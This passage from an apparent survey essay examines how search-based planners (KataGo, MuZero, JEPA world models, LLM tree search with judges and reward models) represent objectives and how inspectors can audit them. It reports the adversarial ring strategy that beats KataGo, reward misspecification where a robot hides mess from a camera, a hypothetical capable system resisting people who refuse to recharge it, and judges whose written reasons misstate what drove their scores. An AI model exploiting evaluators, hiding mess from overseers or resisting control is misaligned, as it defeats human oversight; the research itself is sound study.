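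The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers added a written rule that forbade KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

A second attacker learned to beat the patched KataGo by luring it into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the group. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs, yet it beat KataGo even at search budgets far above what superhuman play requires. KataGo's predicted chance of winning was more than 99% for most of a typical lost game, and it often collapsed only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records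 and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer assistance.

A replica of AlphaZero shares KataGo's weakness. Wang and colleagues report that another group's attacker beat the replica in 65% of games at 800 simulations per move.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but began winning again after further training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others on later networks. The second defence put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, and the third replaced its network with one of a different architecture. New attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring.

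| Program attacked | Simulations per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | No search | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
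| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

Each group of rows involves a different attacker, so the 2023 and 2024 rows don't show that KataGo got worse. The rates at one and ten million simulations are each based on only 50 games.

More search makes KataGo harder to beat, which supports Branwen's argument that programs without planning are even more vulnerable. But the improvement is slow. Increasing the budget about 2,400 times, from 4,096 to ten million simulations, lowered the attacker's win rate by 25 percentage points. At the larger budget, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

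Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never face a strategy that exploits its mistake. If so, KataGo's confident forecasts may have been roughly right for games between two copies of KataGo but badly wrong for games against anyone who knew that strategy.

### A wrong estimate or a different goal

KataGo's forecasts alone can't show whether the network misjudged the ring or had come to value something other than winning, because it would return a high number for the ring position either way.

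Playing a position out is more informative than the network's evaluation of it. Where AlphaZero's search reaches finished games, the network's scores can't outweigh a known result, even if they track something other than the chance of winning. "Estimate" is therefore a fair name for the network's role in the design.

Suppose a programmer edits the chess rules so that the checkmated side wins, but leaves AlphaZero's trained network unchanged. Near the end of a game, the search would find lines in which the program's king is checkmated and steer towards them. In the opening, the search would reach no finished games, so the program would play its first twenty moves much as before, as sound, conventional chess, even though its written goal had been reversed.

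If the network is only mistaken, retraining it on real results from the positions it gets wrong should correct it, and the correction should carry over to similar positions. Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo's corrections carried over poorly, as the retrained networks still lost to variations that humans handle with equal ease. This is weak evidence of a different goal, since a network can also learn the right goal through many special cases.

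Turner counts a system as a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. We can't run this test in Go, because the same rules define both the task and the reward.

The distinction matters to someone who has to repair the system. Because the written rules define the result of a game, they also define what counts as an error in the network's estimate. An inspector can take any value the network gives, have a solver or strong players finish the game, and see how far off the value was. More search and more training on real results then tend to reduce the errors, even if slowly.

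It matters much less to someone who has to predict the next move in midgame. The rules of Go can be read, but where the search stops before the end of the game, it ranks the leaves by a criterion that can only be queried. An inspector who read "win the game" in the code would have predicted that KataGo would rescue its ring of stones, as an amateur would. That prediction would have been wrong in most of the games, even when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move.

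## MuZero and other planners that search inside a learned model

AlphaZero's search relies on code for the rules of the game, which most tasks outside board games don't provide. Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind built MuZero for such tasks. It keeps AlphaZero's search and learns the rest from experience. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Its median score on 57 Atari video games was 2,041%, on a scale where human testers score 100%, which was a record at the time.

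Searching inside a learned model changes what a search log contains. The nodes in MuZero's tree are long lists of numbers, whereas those in AlphaZero's are positions that anyone can set up on a board.

### Three functions and one loss

MuZero's network consists of three functions:

Representation: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

Dynamics: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

Prediction: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns the observations so far, such as the last 32 frames of a video game, into a vector called the hidden state. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward r and the next hidden state. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a policy prior p and a value v. For each move, the program runs h once on the real observations. Each simulation then calls g once to add a hidden state to the tree and f once to score it.

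Atari games award points along the way, so the score that travels up the tree includes the predicted rewards on the path to the leaf. For a leaf l steps below the root, it is

G = r¹ + γr² + … + γˡ⁻¹rˡ + γˡvˡ

A network outputs every r and v in this sum, and only the discount γ is set by hand. Because Atari scores have no fixed range, the program also rescales each average using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far. A complete log has to record those two numbers because they change how much weight an average has relative to the exploration bonus.

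Training takes a stretch of recorded play, feeds the real actions into g for K steps, and compares the predictions at each step with what happened:

loss = Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs from k = 0 to K, and Schrittwieser and colleagues set K to 5. Here u is the actual reward from the environment, and π, z and θ mean the same as in AlphaZero's loss, except in Atari. There, z is the next few actual rewards plus the search's estimate of the rewards after them, so part of the value target comes from the network that is being trained to match it.

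MuZero's loss does not compare the hidden state with a board or a screen. The MuZero paper describes the hidden state as having "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

### Where the rules went

AlphaZero's search uses the rules for transitions, legal moves and finished games. MuZero's network takes over all three jobs inside the tree.

The dynamics function g supplies the transitions. MuZero's code removes illegal moves only at the root, where the program can query the real game. Deeper in the tree, the search can consider illegal moves, such as a rook moving diagonally. The network soon learns to give such moves almost no prior probability, because they never occur in the games it trains on.

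The most important change for finding the objective is how MuZero handles finished games. It scores them with the value network, like any other node, and the search may continue past the end of the game. Training treats a finished game as a state that play cannot leave, so the network learns to predict the same value however far past the end the search goes.

The rules therefore score none of the nodes in a MuZero tree, even one move from checkmate. If a programmer reversed the result of checkmate, AlphaZero would change its play at least near the end of the game, but MuZero would keep trying to checkmate its opponent until training under the new rules had changed its weights. The written criterion still matters during training, when it determines who won each real game. It affects the search only through the network's learned tendency to give some vectors high values.

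In Atari, the trained MuZero needs little search. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that its performance levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, and that it played well with just one, which amounts to taking actions straight from the policy prior. They suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search during training. A log of a one-simulation decision contains no comparison between options for an auditor to follow. In Go, by contrast, MuZero matched search with AlphaZero's perfect simulator even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as the searches it trained on.

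### Many models with the same values

A model that only has to predict rewards, values and moves can leave out a great deal. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, in *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), give an exact condition for such a model to be good enough. They call it properly value equivalent for a set of policies Π if

ṽ_π(s) = v_π(s) for every state s and every policy π in Π

where v_π(s) is the total discounted reward that policy π really earns from state s, and ṽ_π(s) is the total according to the model. The condition restricts only the totals, so many different models can meet it, even when Π contains every possible policy.

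Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and nothing for anything else, and there is a vase beside its route. One model predicts that the vase stays upright, another predicts that the robot smashes it, and a third leaves the vase out. As long as smashing the vase doesn't slow the robot down, all three models assign the same value to every route. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model gives the correct value for every deterministic policy, the best plan in the model is also the best plan in the real environment. The robot can therefore use the third model without losing any reward, but an inspector may be unable to tell from the search tree whether the planned route breaks the vase.

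MuZero's training falls well short of the condition in that proof. Grimm and colleagues show, under a smoothness assumption and some simplifications, that MuZero's loss bounds the model's error for one policy, the one MuZero follows while it collects data. If Π leaves out the only optimal policy, the model can undervalue that policy and the search can miss it.

The hidden states can also diverge from the network's own encoding of real observations. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero with hidden states of only four numbers on MountainCar, a simple control task whose true state is just a position and a velocity. The vectors h produced from real observations preserved much of the true layout of positions and velocities, although MuZero was not trained to preserve it. The researchers then traced a successful run in two ways, by encoding each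 real observation with h and by encoding only the first one and applying g from there on. The two paths should have coincided, but the second ran through a completely different region, and repeated experiments gave the same result.

MuZero's loss has no term that makes predicted hidden states match the encodings of real observations. An inspector could therefore encode thousands of known situations and still find that the vectors in the search tree match none of them. De Vries and colleagues propose two extra training terms to address this. One penalizes the distance between the predicted vector and the encoding of the observation that actually followed. The other trains a decoder to turn predicted vectors back into observations.

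### Where the learned model is accurate

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how well MuZero's learned model predicts rewards. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. For a given state and sequence of actions, they compared the discounted rewards the model predicted with those the real environment gave.

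The predictions were almost perfect one or two steps ahead and got steadily worse further out, even for the agent's usual behaviour and within the number of steps used in training. The researchers then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games, and found larger errors for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. A deeper search in such a model would not have found those policies, because the model didn't rate them as good.

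To test whether the learned model could support planning, He and colleagues removed the value network and scored leaves by random play inside the model. They also replaced the policy prior with equal weights so that it would not guide the search. In Cart Pole this worked to some extent, though much less well than the same search with the true dynamics. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely. When they restored the prior, planning did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. These experiments used small games and a stripped-down MuZero. The complete program, with its value network, played much better with search than without.

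The prior mostly saves time in AlphaZero, but in MuZero it also keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is most accurate. In Cart Pole, He et al. found that simulations guided by the prior had smaller errors than unguided ones.

This creates a difficulty for inspection by query. Baier and Kaisers's prototype lets an auditor ask why the program neglected a move and run extra simulations on it. Those simulations follow the actual rules of Connect Four, so they show what the move really leads to, but in MuZero they would explore the part of the learned model least likely to be right.

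### Turning hidden states back into pictures

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on two board games and three Atari games, together with the decoder such an auditor would want, a network that reconstructs the board or screen from the hidden state. The table compares playing strength with and without the decoder, and describes the images decoded from real observations before any look-ahead. Strength in the board games is an Elo rating, with the version without a decoder set at 1,000.

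| Game | Without decoder | With decoder | Decoded picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, 9×9 board | 1,000 | 1,089 | Stones accurate |
| Gomoku | 1,000 | 1,049 | Mostly accurate, with some faint false stones |
| Breakout | 383 | 359 | Outlines accurate, ball missing |
| Ms. Pacman | 3,733 | 4,529 | Moving figures blurred |
| Pong | 20.1 | 19.7 | Ball blurred |

The decoder did not clearly harm play. The gains in the table probably mean little, since the Go rating varied between 919 and 1,131 across eight settings of the extra training terms, with no clear pattern. If larger systems also play no worse with a decoder, making their nodes readable requires little beyond the computing power to train it. But the decoder trains jointly with the rest of the network and shapes its hidden states, so it must be included from the start of training. The pictures therefore show how MuZero plans when trained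 with a decoder, and an ordinary MuZero may plan differently.

The decoded pictures get worse deeper into the search. Training had unrolled the model for five steps. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed close to the true ones beyond that point but had blurred by step 20. In the Atari games, the decoded pictures became inaccurate soon after the fifth step, starting with small moving objects.

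Guei and colleagues also decoded a complete search tree into board pictures for Gomoku, in which Black and White each try to get five stones in a row. The pictures were clear for positions that could occur in a real game and blurred for impossible ones, such as one where a player had put a stone on an occupied point. In one branch, the search continued after Black had won and White also completed a row of five, but the value still favoured Black. Values generally stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of a game, so in Gomoku the network had learned a good substitute for the missing rule that ends the game. An auditor could treat a blurred picture as a warning that the search has reached positions unfamiliar to the network.

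The decoded picture of Breakout omits the ball, probably because a few pixels hardly affect the reconstruction error. A program that scores 359 points must still have some information about where the ball is. A decoder can show roughly which situation a node stands for, but the value function's input is the hidden state, not the picture. Two nodes with identical pictures can therefore receive different values, for reasons that neither picture shows.

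The same study helps explain how MuZero plays well despite a faulty model. In Go, the errors in successive values partly cancelled out when the search averaged those values. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, the errors did not cancel enough, and play got worse once the search grew to thousands of simulations.

### When people's judgments supply the reward

MuZero learns from a score that its environment supplies. When no score has been specified, a system can learn one from human ratings. Since 2018, alignment researchers have discussed a design of this kind as an example of a system that could be very capable and unsafe. In this design, one network predicts what the system would observe after a sequence of actions, and a second predicts how people would rate that sequence. The second network is trained on people's ratings of the sequences that the system currently ranks as most promising. AlphaZero's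 training method then produces a policy and a value network, using the first network as the simulator and the second as the score.

This design is easier to inspect than MuZero in one respect, because its simulator has to predict observations that people can look at and mark. The objective is harder to locate, because it is approximated several times. The value network may differ from the reward network, and the reward network from the marks that people would give. Those marks may also differ from what people would want if they knew everything, because a camera can show a tidy room when the robot has pushed the mess out of view.

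An inspector can detect the first kind of error by adding up the learned rewards along a predicted path, and the second by asking people to mark new sequences. The third doesn't show up in any comparison between the system's parts and its training data. It becomes more likely as plans get more complicated, because people who can't follow the reasons for individual actions can only judge whether the predicted results look good.

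### LeCun's fixed costs

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has long advocated a design meant to keep the objective out of training's hands. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, presents it as a way to make systems "controllable & safe" by design and not by fine-tuning. A perception network encodes the present situation, and a learned world model predicts how the encoded state changes with each action. The planner looks for the actions that minimize a total cost:

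total cost = C_task(s_T) + Σₜ C_guard(sₜ)

The task cost measures how far the final predicted state s_T is from the goal. The guardrail costs are fixed safety terms that apply to every state along the way. LeCun lists tree search as one of several methods for minimizing these costs. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a cost module with two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and computes immediate discomfort, such as damage to the robot or the violation of a coded constraint. The critic is trainable and predicts future intrinsic cost, much as AlphaZero's value network predicts the result of a game.

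Unlike MuZero's search, this one again contains terms that people chose and that training cannot change. A designer can also add a guardrail or change the task without retraining the world model.

But a cost can be fixed without being readable. The cost module receives the state of the world as the perception network encodes it or the world model predicts it. A line of code can test a robot's present battery charge from a sensor reading, but the charge ten steps into a plan exists only as part of a predicted vector, and the system has to extract it. A rule such as "no person within a metre of the blade" needs a trained recognizer even in the present, so learned weights would determine what counts as a person even if the distance limit were written in code.

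The plans in LeCun's proposal also have several levels. In his example of a trip from New York University to Paris, the top level minimizes the distance to Paris, and its predictions set subgoals for the levels below, such as getting to the airport. A learned model therefore produces the objectives at the lower levels.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the alignment researcher Steve Byrnes asks what code would go into the intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper, which first set out the design, suggests terms for hunger, pain and curiosity, along with social terms that reward human company, praise and joy. The hunger term is easy to write, because code can check the battery. But a cost may be bad even if everyone can read it, and Byrnes objects that this term would be dangerous in a capable system, which would have a reason to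 stop people from refusing to recharge it.

Byrnes has to guess how the social terms would be implemented. People might rate video frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a nearby human is happy or in pain. Engineers would then train a network to predict a weighted total of the ratings, freeze it, and install it as part of the intrinsic cost. Byrnes sees two separate generalization problems with this approach.

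The frozen scorer has to judge scenes unlike any that people rated. Byrnes imagines a system that makes its own films of happy people and discovers that certain odd textures push the score far higher than any real scene does. The critic has to estimate the future intrinsic cost of plans unlike anything the system has tried, and a system able to invent new technology would have many such plans to consider. These errors are independent, since a bad critic can mispredict the output of a perfect scorer and a perfect critic would accurately predict the output of a bad one. Byrnes adds that the planner makes both problems worse, because a search for the lowest predicted cost also finds the places where the prediction is wrong.

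Freezing the scorer keeps it from drifting but also preserves any mistakes it had when engineers installed it. The critic, though, can keep learning. In his lecture, LeCun recommends using reinforcement learning to adjust the critic or the world model when a plan's outcome differs from the prediction. This protects against small errors, but the correction comes only after the system has carried out the plan.

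Byrnes's argument depends on a guess about an unfinished design, and it might not apply if the social terms were built in a better way. LeCun still treats the problem as one of engineering. According to *图灵奖得主杨立昆*, from the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026), he said in Seoul in October 2026 that recent security incidents with AI agents had exposed flaws in existing protections, and that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risks. Byrnes asked for something more specific, the code for a cost that gives strong reason to expect good behaviour.

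### Goals given as pictures

LeCun's proposal for the world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an encoding of the future instead of its pixels. Researchers have since built many planners on such models, and most of them specify the task with a picture. The user supplies an image of the desired result. The planner encodes it as a vector z_g and looks for actions that bring the predicted final state close to it. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) gives the usual objective:

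minimize ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²

where ẑ_T is the state that the model predicts after T actions. This differs from older planners with learned models, such as Dreamer and TD-MPC, whose reward and value networks belong to one task. The world model in *LiND-JEPA* (2026) learns from recordings of observations and actions, with no rewards or task labels. Its training contains no goal for the network to learn wrongly, and a new goal requires only a new picture.

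The encoder determines what counts as close to the goal picture, even though anyone can look at that picture and the cost formula fits on a line. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) shows that closeness measured this way can be far from what the user means. In DotWall, one of the paper's test environments, a ball has to reach a target, sometimes through a doorway in a dividing wall. A ready-made image encoder turns each picture into 256 vectors of 1,280 numbers, and the cost is the mean squared difference from the goal picture over all of them. The search code tries sequences of actions in the learned model, executes the first action of the best one, and plans again.

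A map of this cost was made by placing the ball at every permitted position, encoding the real image and comparing it with the goal. The map involved no predictions, so any fault in it came from the cost and not the world model. The cost was a good guide near the target, but further away it often favoured positions just across the wall, which look almost the same as the goal but are far from it by the permitted route. The planner reached the target in 21 of 25 trials when the ball started in the same room as the target, and in 6 of 25 when it started in the other room.

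They corrected the cost with a small trained network, called an adapter, that transforms both encodings before the comparison. It starts out changing nothing. The planner first attempts easy starts close to the goal, where the original cost works. On each successful run, a later picture should usually be nearer to success than an earlier one, so training penalizes the adapter when the order comes out wrong:

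penalty = max{0, m + c(later) − c(earlier)}

Here c is the adapted cost, and m is the margin by which the later picture's cost should be lower. The planner then uses the improved cost to plan from starting points further away, and this repeats until the starting points cover the whole space. On goals that the adapter had not trained on, success rose from 27 to 49 trials out of 50 in DotWall and from 82% to 96% in a second maze. The encoder, world model and search did not change.

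*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) reports that the plain distance between encoded states can have many local minima where a planner gets stuck. It therefore trains the encoder so that the distance matches a value function, which estimates the cost of reaching one state from another. The planner still minimizes a distance, but that distance now represents a learned value.

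A picture also specifies more than the user cares about. If someone has moved a cup in the background since the user took the picture, the cup's new position also counts as a difference from the goal. Coordinates would avoid this, and *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) lets the user give them for the target's position. Since the planner compares vectors, a second trained network has to convert the coordinates, which the user can read, into the goal vector that the planner aims for. The coordinates fix only a small part of the scene, and the network fills in most of the rest from the present scene. Where several results are plausible, a simple version of the network predicts their average, which may not match any vector the encoder could produce from a scene.

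*Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) trains the world model's vectors to agree with measured physical states. If that agreement held over several steps of prediction, an inspector could read an object's position from a node in the plan and check it against a guardrail written in metres.

Adding a trained part to the cost function can even make the objective easier to predict. Mylonas and Spyropoulos tested 16 combinations of goal and wall layout that the adapter had never seen, checking whether the cost function ranked pairs of positions in the same order as the length of the shortest permitted route to the goal. The original cost function did so for 71.9% of pairs and the adapted one for 85.8%. The rule "prefer the shorter route to the goal" therefore predicts the adapted planner's rankings better than the original's, though it is still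 wrong for about one pair in seven. This check is possible because anyone can compute the shortest route through a maze. Mylonas and Spyropoulos point out that for a robot arranging scattered blocks into a shape, it may be hard to say what counts as progress.

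## Language-model search: readable steps, learned scores

A node in MuZero's search tree is a vector, and people need a trained decoder to get even a rough idea of what it represents. When a program searches over a language model's reasoning, each node is a piece of text, such as the first three lines of an algebra solution, which anyone who knows some algebra can check.

Text also makes a tree easier to build. Tree search usually needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try something else. A program can return a language model to any earlier point by pasting the text up to that point into the model's input, as Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*.

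### How a program grows a tree of text

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a search program built around OpenAI's GPT-4. One test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with the basic arithmetic operations to make 24. Suppose the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. The program puts them in a prompt for possible next steps, and GPT-4 might return "13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4, 4, 10)". The program then uses a second prompt to have GPT-4 rate whether the remaining numbers can reach 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It collects three ratings for each proposal and converts them into a score. It keeps the five best proposals, generates next steps from each, and stops after three equations, when one number is left.

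The program solved 74 of 100 fairly hard games, while GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote out a single chain of reasoning. Extra attempts explain only part of the difference, because 100 separate chains per game included a correct one in only 49% of games.

### What scores the text

Tree of Thoughts uses the same model to propose steps and to score them. So does LATS, the program built by Zhou and colleagues, but LATS also lets the model act between steps, for instance by looking up a Wikipedia page, and adds what it finds to the node before scoring. The scoring prompt tells the model to analyse the attempt so far and end with a whole number from 1 to 10. The program then computes

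V(s) = λ × LM(s) + (1 − λ) × SC(s)

LM(s) is the model's score for state s. SC(s) is a self-consistency score, which favours actions the model proposes repeatedly from the same state. λ is set by hand to 0.5 for question answering and 0.8 for programming.

On 100 questions that required facts from several Wikipedia passages, LATS with GPT-3.5 answered 63% correctly, compared with 37% without the model's scores. In this test the program got feedback from the environment on whether each submitted answer was right, so it needed the scores to guide the search towards good answers but not to identify them.

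When an attempt fails, LATS has the model write a reflection on what went wrong and adds it to later prompts, including the scoring prompts. The same node could therefore get a different score later in the search, even with the same instructions and weights. Explaining such a score requires a log of the complete prompt that produced it.

Other programs use networks trained for scoring. An outcome reward model estimates whether a finished solution's answer is right, so it gives little guidance until a branch is complete. A process reward model scores every step. The pipeline in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) splits a solution at blank lines, inserts a marker after each step, and takes the probability that the network assigns to "correct" at that marker. It also removes the model's preliminary thinking before passing the solution to its reward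 models, so an inspector who reads the full text may see more than the reward models did. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a process reward model that writes a rationale before its verdict on each step.

A program can also use a general-purpose model as a judge by giving it a grading prompt. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*, ask a model whether the reasoning so far is correct. The score is +p if the model answers "Yes" with probability p, and −p if it answers "No" with probability p. If the model always gives the likelier answer, the score jumps from −0.51 to +0.51 when the probability of "Yes" rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The pipeline that strips out the thinking divides the probability of "Yes" by the total for "Yes" and "No", so the same change would move its score by only 0.02. An inspector can find this difference in the code without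 knowing anything about the network.

In RAP, a 2023 program, the language model predicts both the next state and the reward. Wei and colleagues describe this as using the model as a world model. The arrangement is close to MuZero's, except that the predicted states are sentences rather than vectors. An inspector can read a predicted state and compare it with what really happens. The prediction may be wrong, though, and Zhou and colleagues note that RAP suits only tasks where the model predicts states accurately.

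Some programs combine several evaluators. Wei and colleagues give the formula from one of them, AlphaLLM:

Q = β₁ × V + β₂ × R_process + β₃ × R_outcome

Here V is a learned value, and the other two terms come from a process reward model and an outcome reward model. The three weights β are readable settings applied to network outputs, like the settings in KataGo's utility formula.

### What a readable prompt leaves out

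These programs are easier to inspect than MuZero because people can read the states in the log and write new ones. An inspector who suspects that an evaluator favours confident wording can rewrite a node in a hesitant tone and have the evaluator score it again, which nobody can do by hand with one of MuZero's vectors.

Prompted evaluators add a third advantage because their instructions are in plain language. Yao and colleagues argue that this kind of search makes a model's decisions easier to interpret, since its intermediate steps are readable reasoning. This is true of the steps, but the grading prompt only states what the evaluator is supposed to reward, and the ranking depends on how the network applies it.

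Yao and colleagues found an example in crosswords. Their program asked GPT-4 whether each remaining clue could still have an answer that fitted the letters on the board, and abandoned the branch if GPT-4 judged any clue impossible. GPT-4 sometimes rejected boards that were completely correct. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". Someone who had read the prompt and looked the word up in a large dictionary would have expected GPT-4 to accept it.

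Without this pruning, the program found the correct solution to 4 of 20 puzzles, including 3 that it could not solve within 100 steps with pruning on. But it usually failed to pick those solutions as its final output, and the share of correct words fell from 60% to 41.5%. The evaluator helped overall, but it made errors that a reader could not see in its instructions.

A judge model's scores can depend as much on the wording of the question as on the choice of model. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested three judge models on explanations of why a request had been denied. Each judge rated 2,800 explanations from 20 models. An exact check could show whether changing the facts each explanation named would get the request allowed. When the prompt asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5.

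The correctness ratings were little better than chance at identifying explanations that would work as advice. Their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counted as half, was 0.56 to 0.62, where chance is 0.5. A correct explanation may not be good advice, but the ratings did no better at tracking the explanations' fidelity, at 0.54 to 0.56. One of the judges reached 0.97 when asked directly about the outcome.

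The order of the questions also mattered. The same judge's ratings of general quality scored 0.94 when the researchers asked about the outcome first in the same prompt, and 0.89 when they asked about quality alone. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges often gave one answer the higher score when rating two answers separately, then preferred the other in a direct comparison. A program that scores nodes one at a time may therefore search towards different results from one that compares them in pairs, even with the same judge and stated standard.

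### Do a judge's written reasons set its score?

Many judges write an explanation before they give a score. If the score were based on that explanation, the log would be close to a readable record of the objective.

Writing out reasons changes a judge's verdicts. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, judges were less consistent on both the easy and the hard test sets when told not to explain their verdicts. This doesn't show that the written reasons determined the verdicts.

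Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested the second point by changing things that should not matter. They had five open-weight models (7 to 9 billion parameters each) compare pairs of summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by one language model, so neither should have been preferred. They labelled one summary as a language model's and the other as an older, extractive program's, swapped the labels, or replaced them with meaningless badges.

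When a judge was shown false labels and then the true ones, it changed its verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, although the texts were the same. Directly prompted judges, however, hardly moved towards the summary that the false labels favoured. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations changed a great deal. The paper reports an average difference of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this is hard to reconcile with its formula and may instead be the share of explanations that changed noticeably. Because new wording can express the same reason, stronger evidence comes from two of the five models, whose explanations often favoured whichever label was shown. This happened in about 43% of unchanged verdicts for Mistral and 25% to 35% for Llama.

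The researchers also padded one summary with repetition. Between 30% and 55% of the directly prompted judges' explanations echoed the padding, for instance by treating length as detail. Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding raised this to between 48% and 70%. The more detailed instructions therefore gave an inspector a less accurate idea of what affected the score, even though there was more to read.

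Another procedure worked better. The judge first wrote notes under each criterion and quoted the passages that supported them. The program then locked the notes, and the judge had to score from them alone. Echoes of the padding fell to 15–26%, and reversals after the labels changed fell to 5–22%. Some of this improvement probably comes from ties, since judges using the procedure rated 82–94% of the near-identical pairs equal, while directly prompted judges almost never did. The experiments cover only small models and summaries, and the results have no confidence intervals.

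*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a similar gap outside judging. The researchers inserted reasoning into models' thinking that led them to leave an expected item out of a list, then asked why the item was missing. The models did not mention the inserted reasoning in their explanations.

An inspector can check a judge's stated reason by acting on it. If the judge marked a node down for an arithmetic slip, the inspector can correct the slip, change nothing else and resubmit the node. If the score doesn't rise, the slip was probably not what lowered it. This tests only one reason for one node, and a search may score thousands of nodes.

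### Two ways to combine the same step scores

A process reward model scores each step separately, but the search has to compare whole chains of steps. Programmers therefore write a rule that combines each chain's step scores into one, and the choice of rule alone can determine which chain wins.

Suppose a process reward model scores two five-step chains. In chain A, every step scores 0.9. In chain B, four steps score 0.99 and one scores 0.65. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* lists four ways to combine such scores, with the product as the default.

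| Rule | Chain A | Chain B | Chain preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the scores | 0.590 | 0.624 | B |
| Lowest score | 0.900 | 0.650 | A |
| Mean score | 0.900 | 0.922 | B |
| Score of the last step | 0.900 | 0.990 (0.650 if the weak step is last) | B (A if the weak step is last) |

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual reason for multiplying step scores, which is that a single wrong step invalidates the whole path. If every score is either 0 or 1, the product and the minimum are the same, and both are 0 if any step fails. They can differ only when some scores are fractions. Several slightly doubtful steps can then make the product low, while the minimum depends only on the worst step.

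*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) scores a solution by multiplying the scores of its steps. This product would be the probability that the whole solution is right if each score were the true probability that a step is right, given that the earlier steps are right. The product also penalizes length. Ten steps scored at 0.9 each give 0.349, so a solution can lose simply because it writes out more intermediate steps.

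An auditor can work out from the code and the log that chain A would have had the higher product if the weak step in chain B had scored less than about 0.615. As with AlphaZero's leaf scores, the log doesn't show why the network gave that step 0.65. The step may contain a mistake, or it may be a valid argument in unusual notation.

More elaborate rules have the same limit. In *PRISM* (2026), a verifier labels each step correct, neutral or incorrect and then gives a verdict on the final answer. The code caps the score below 0.3 if the verdict is "incorrect" and starts it at 0.5 if the verdict is "correct". An inspector can therefore be sure that no solution the verifier rejects will outrank one it accepts, regardless of how it labels their steps, but the verdict is still a language model's judgment.

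*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains the scorer to report how reliable each score is and marks down the unreliable ones:

adjusted score = μ − 0.5 × √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

Here μ is the usual step score and κ is a learned measure of its reliability. A step with μ = 0.9 gets 0.885 if κ is 99, but 0.85 if κ is 8. The formula shows how much the program lowers a score based on its reliability, but it also adds a second number per step that can be explained only by examining the network.

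### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

By early 2025, the most prominent negative evidence came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its reasoning model, reports unsuccessful attempts to use both process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search.

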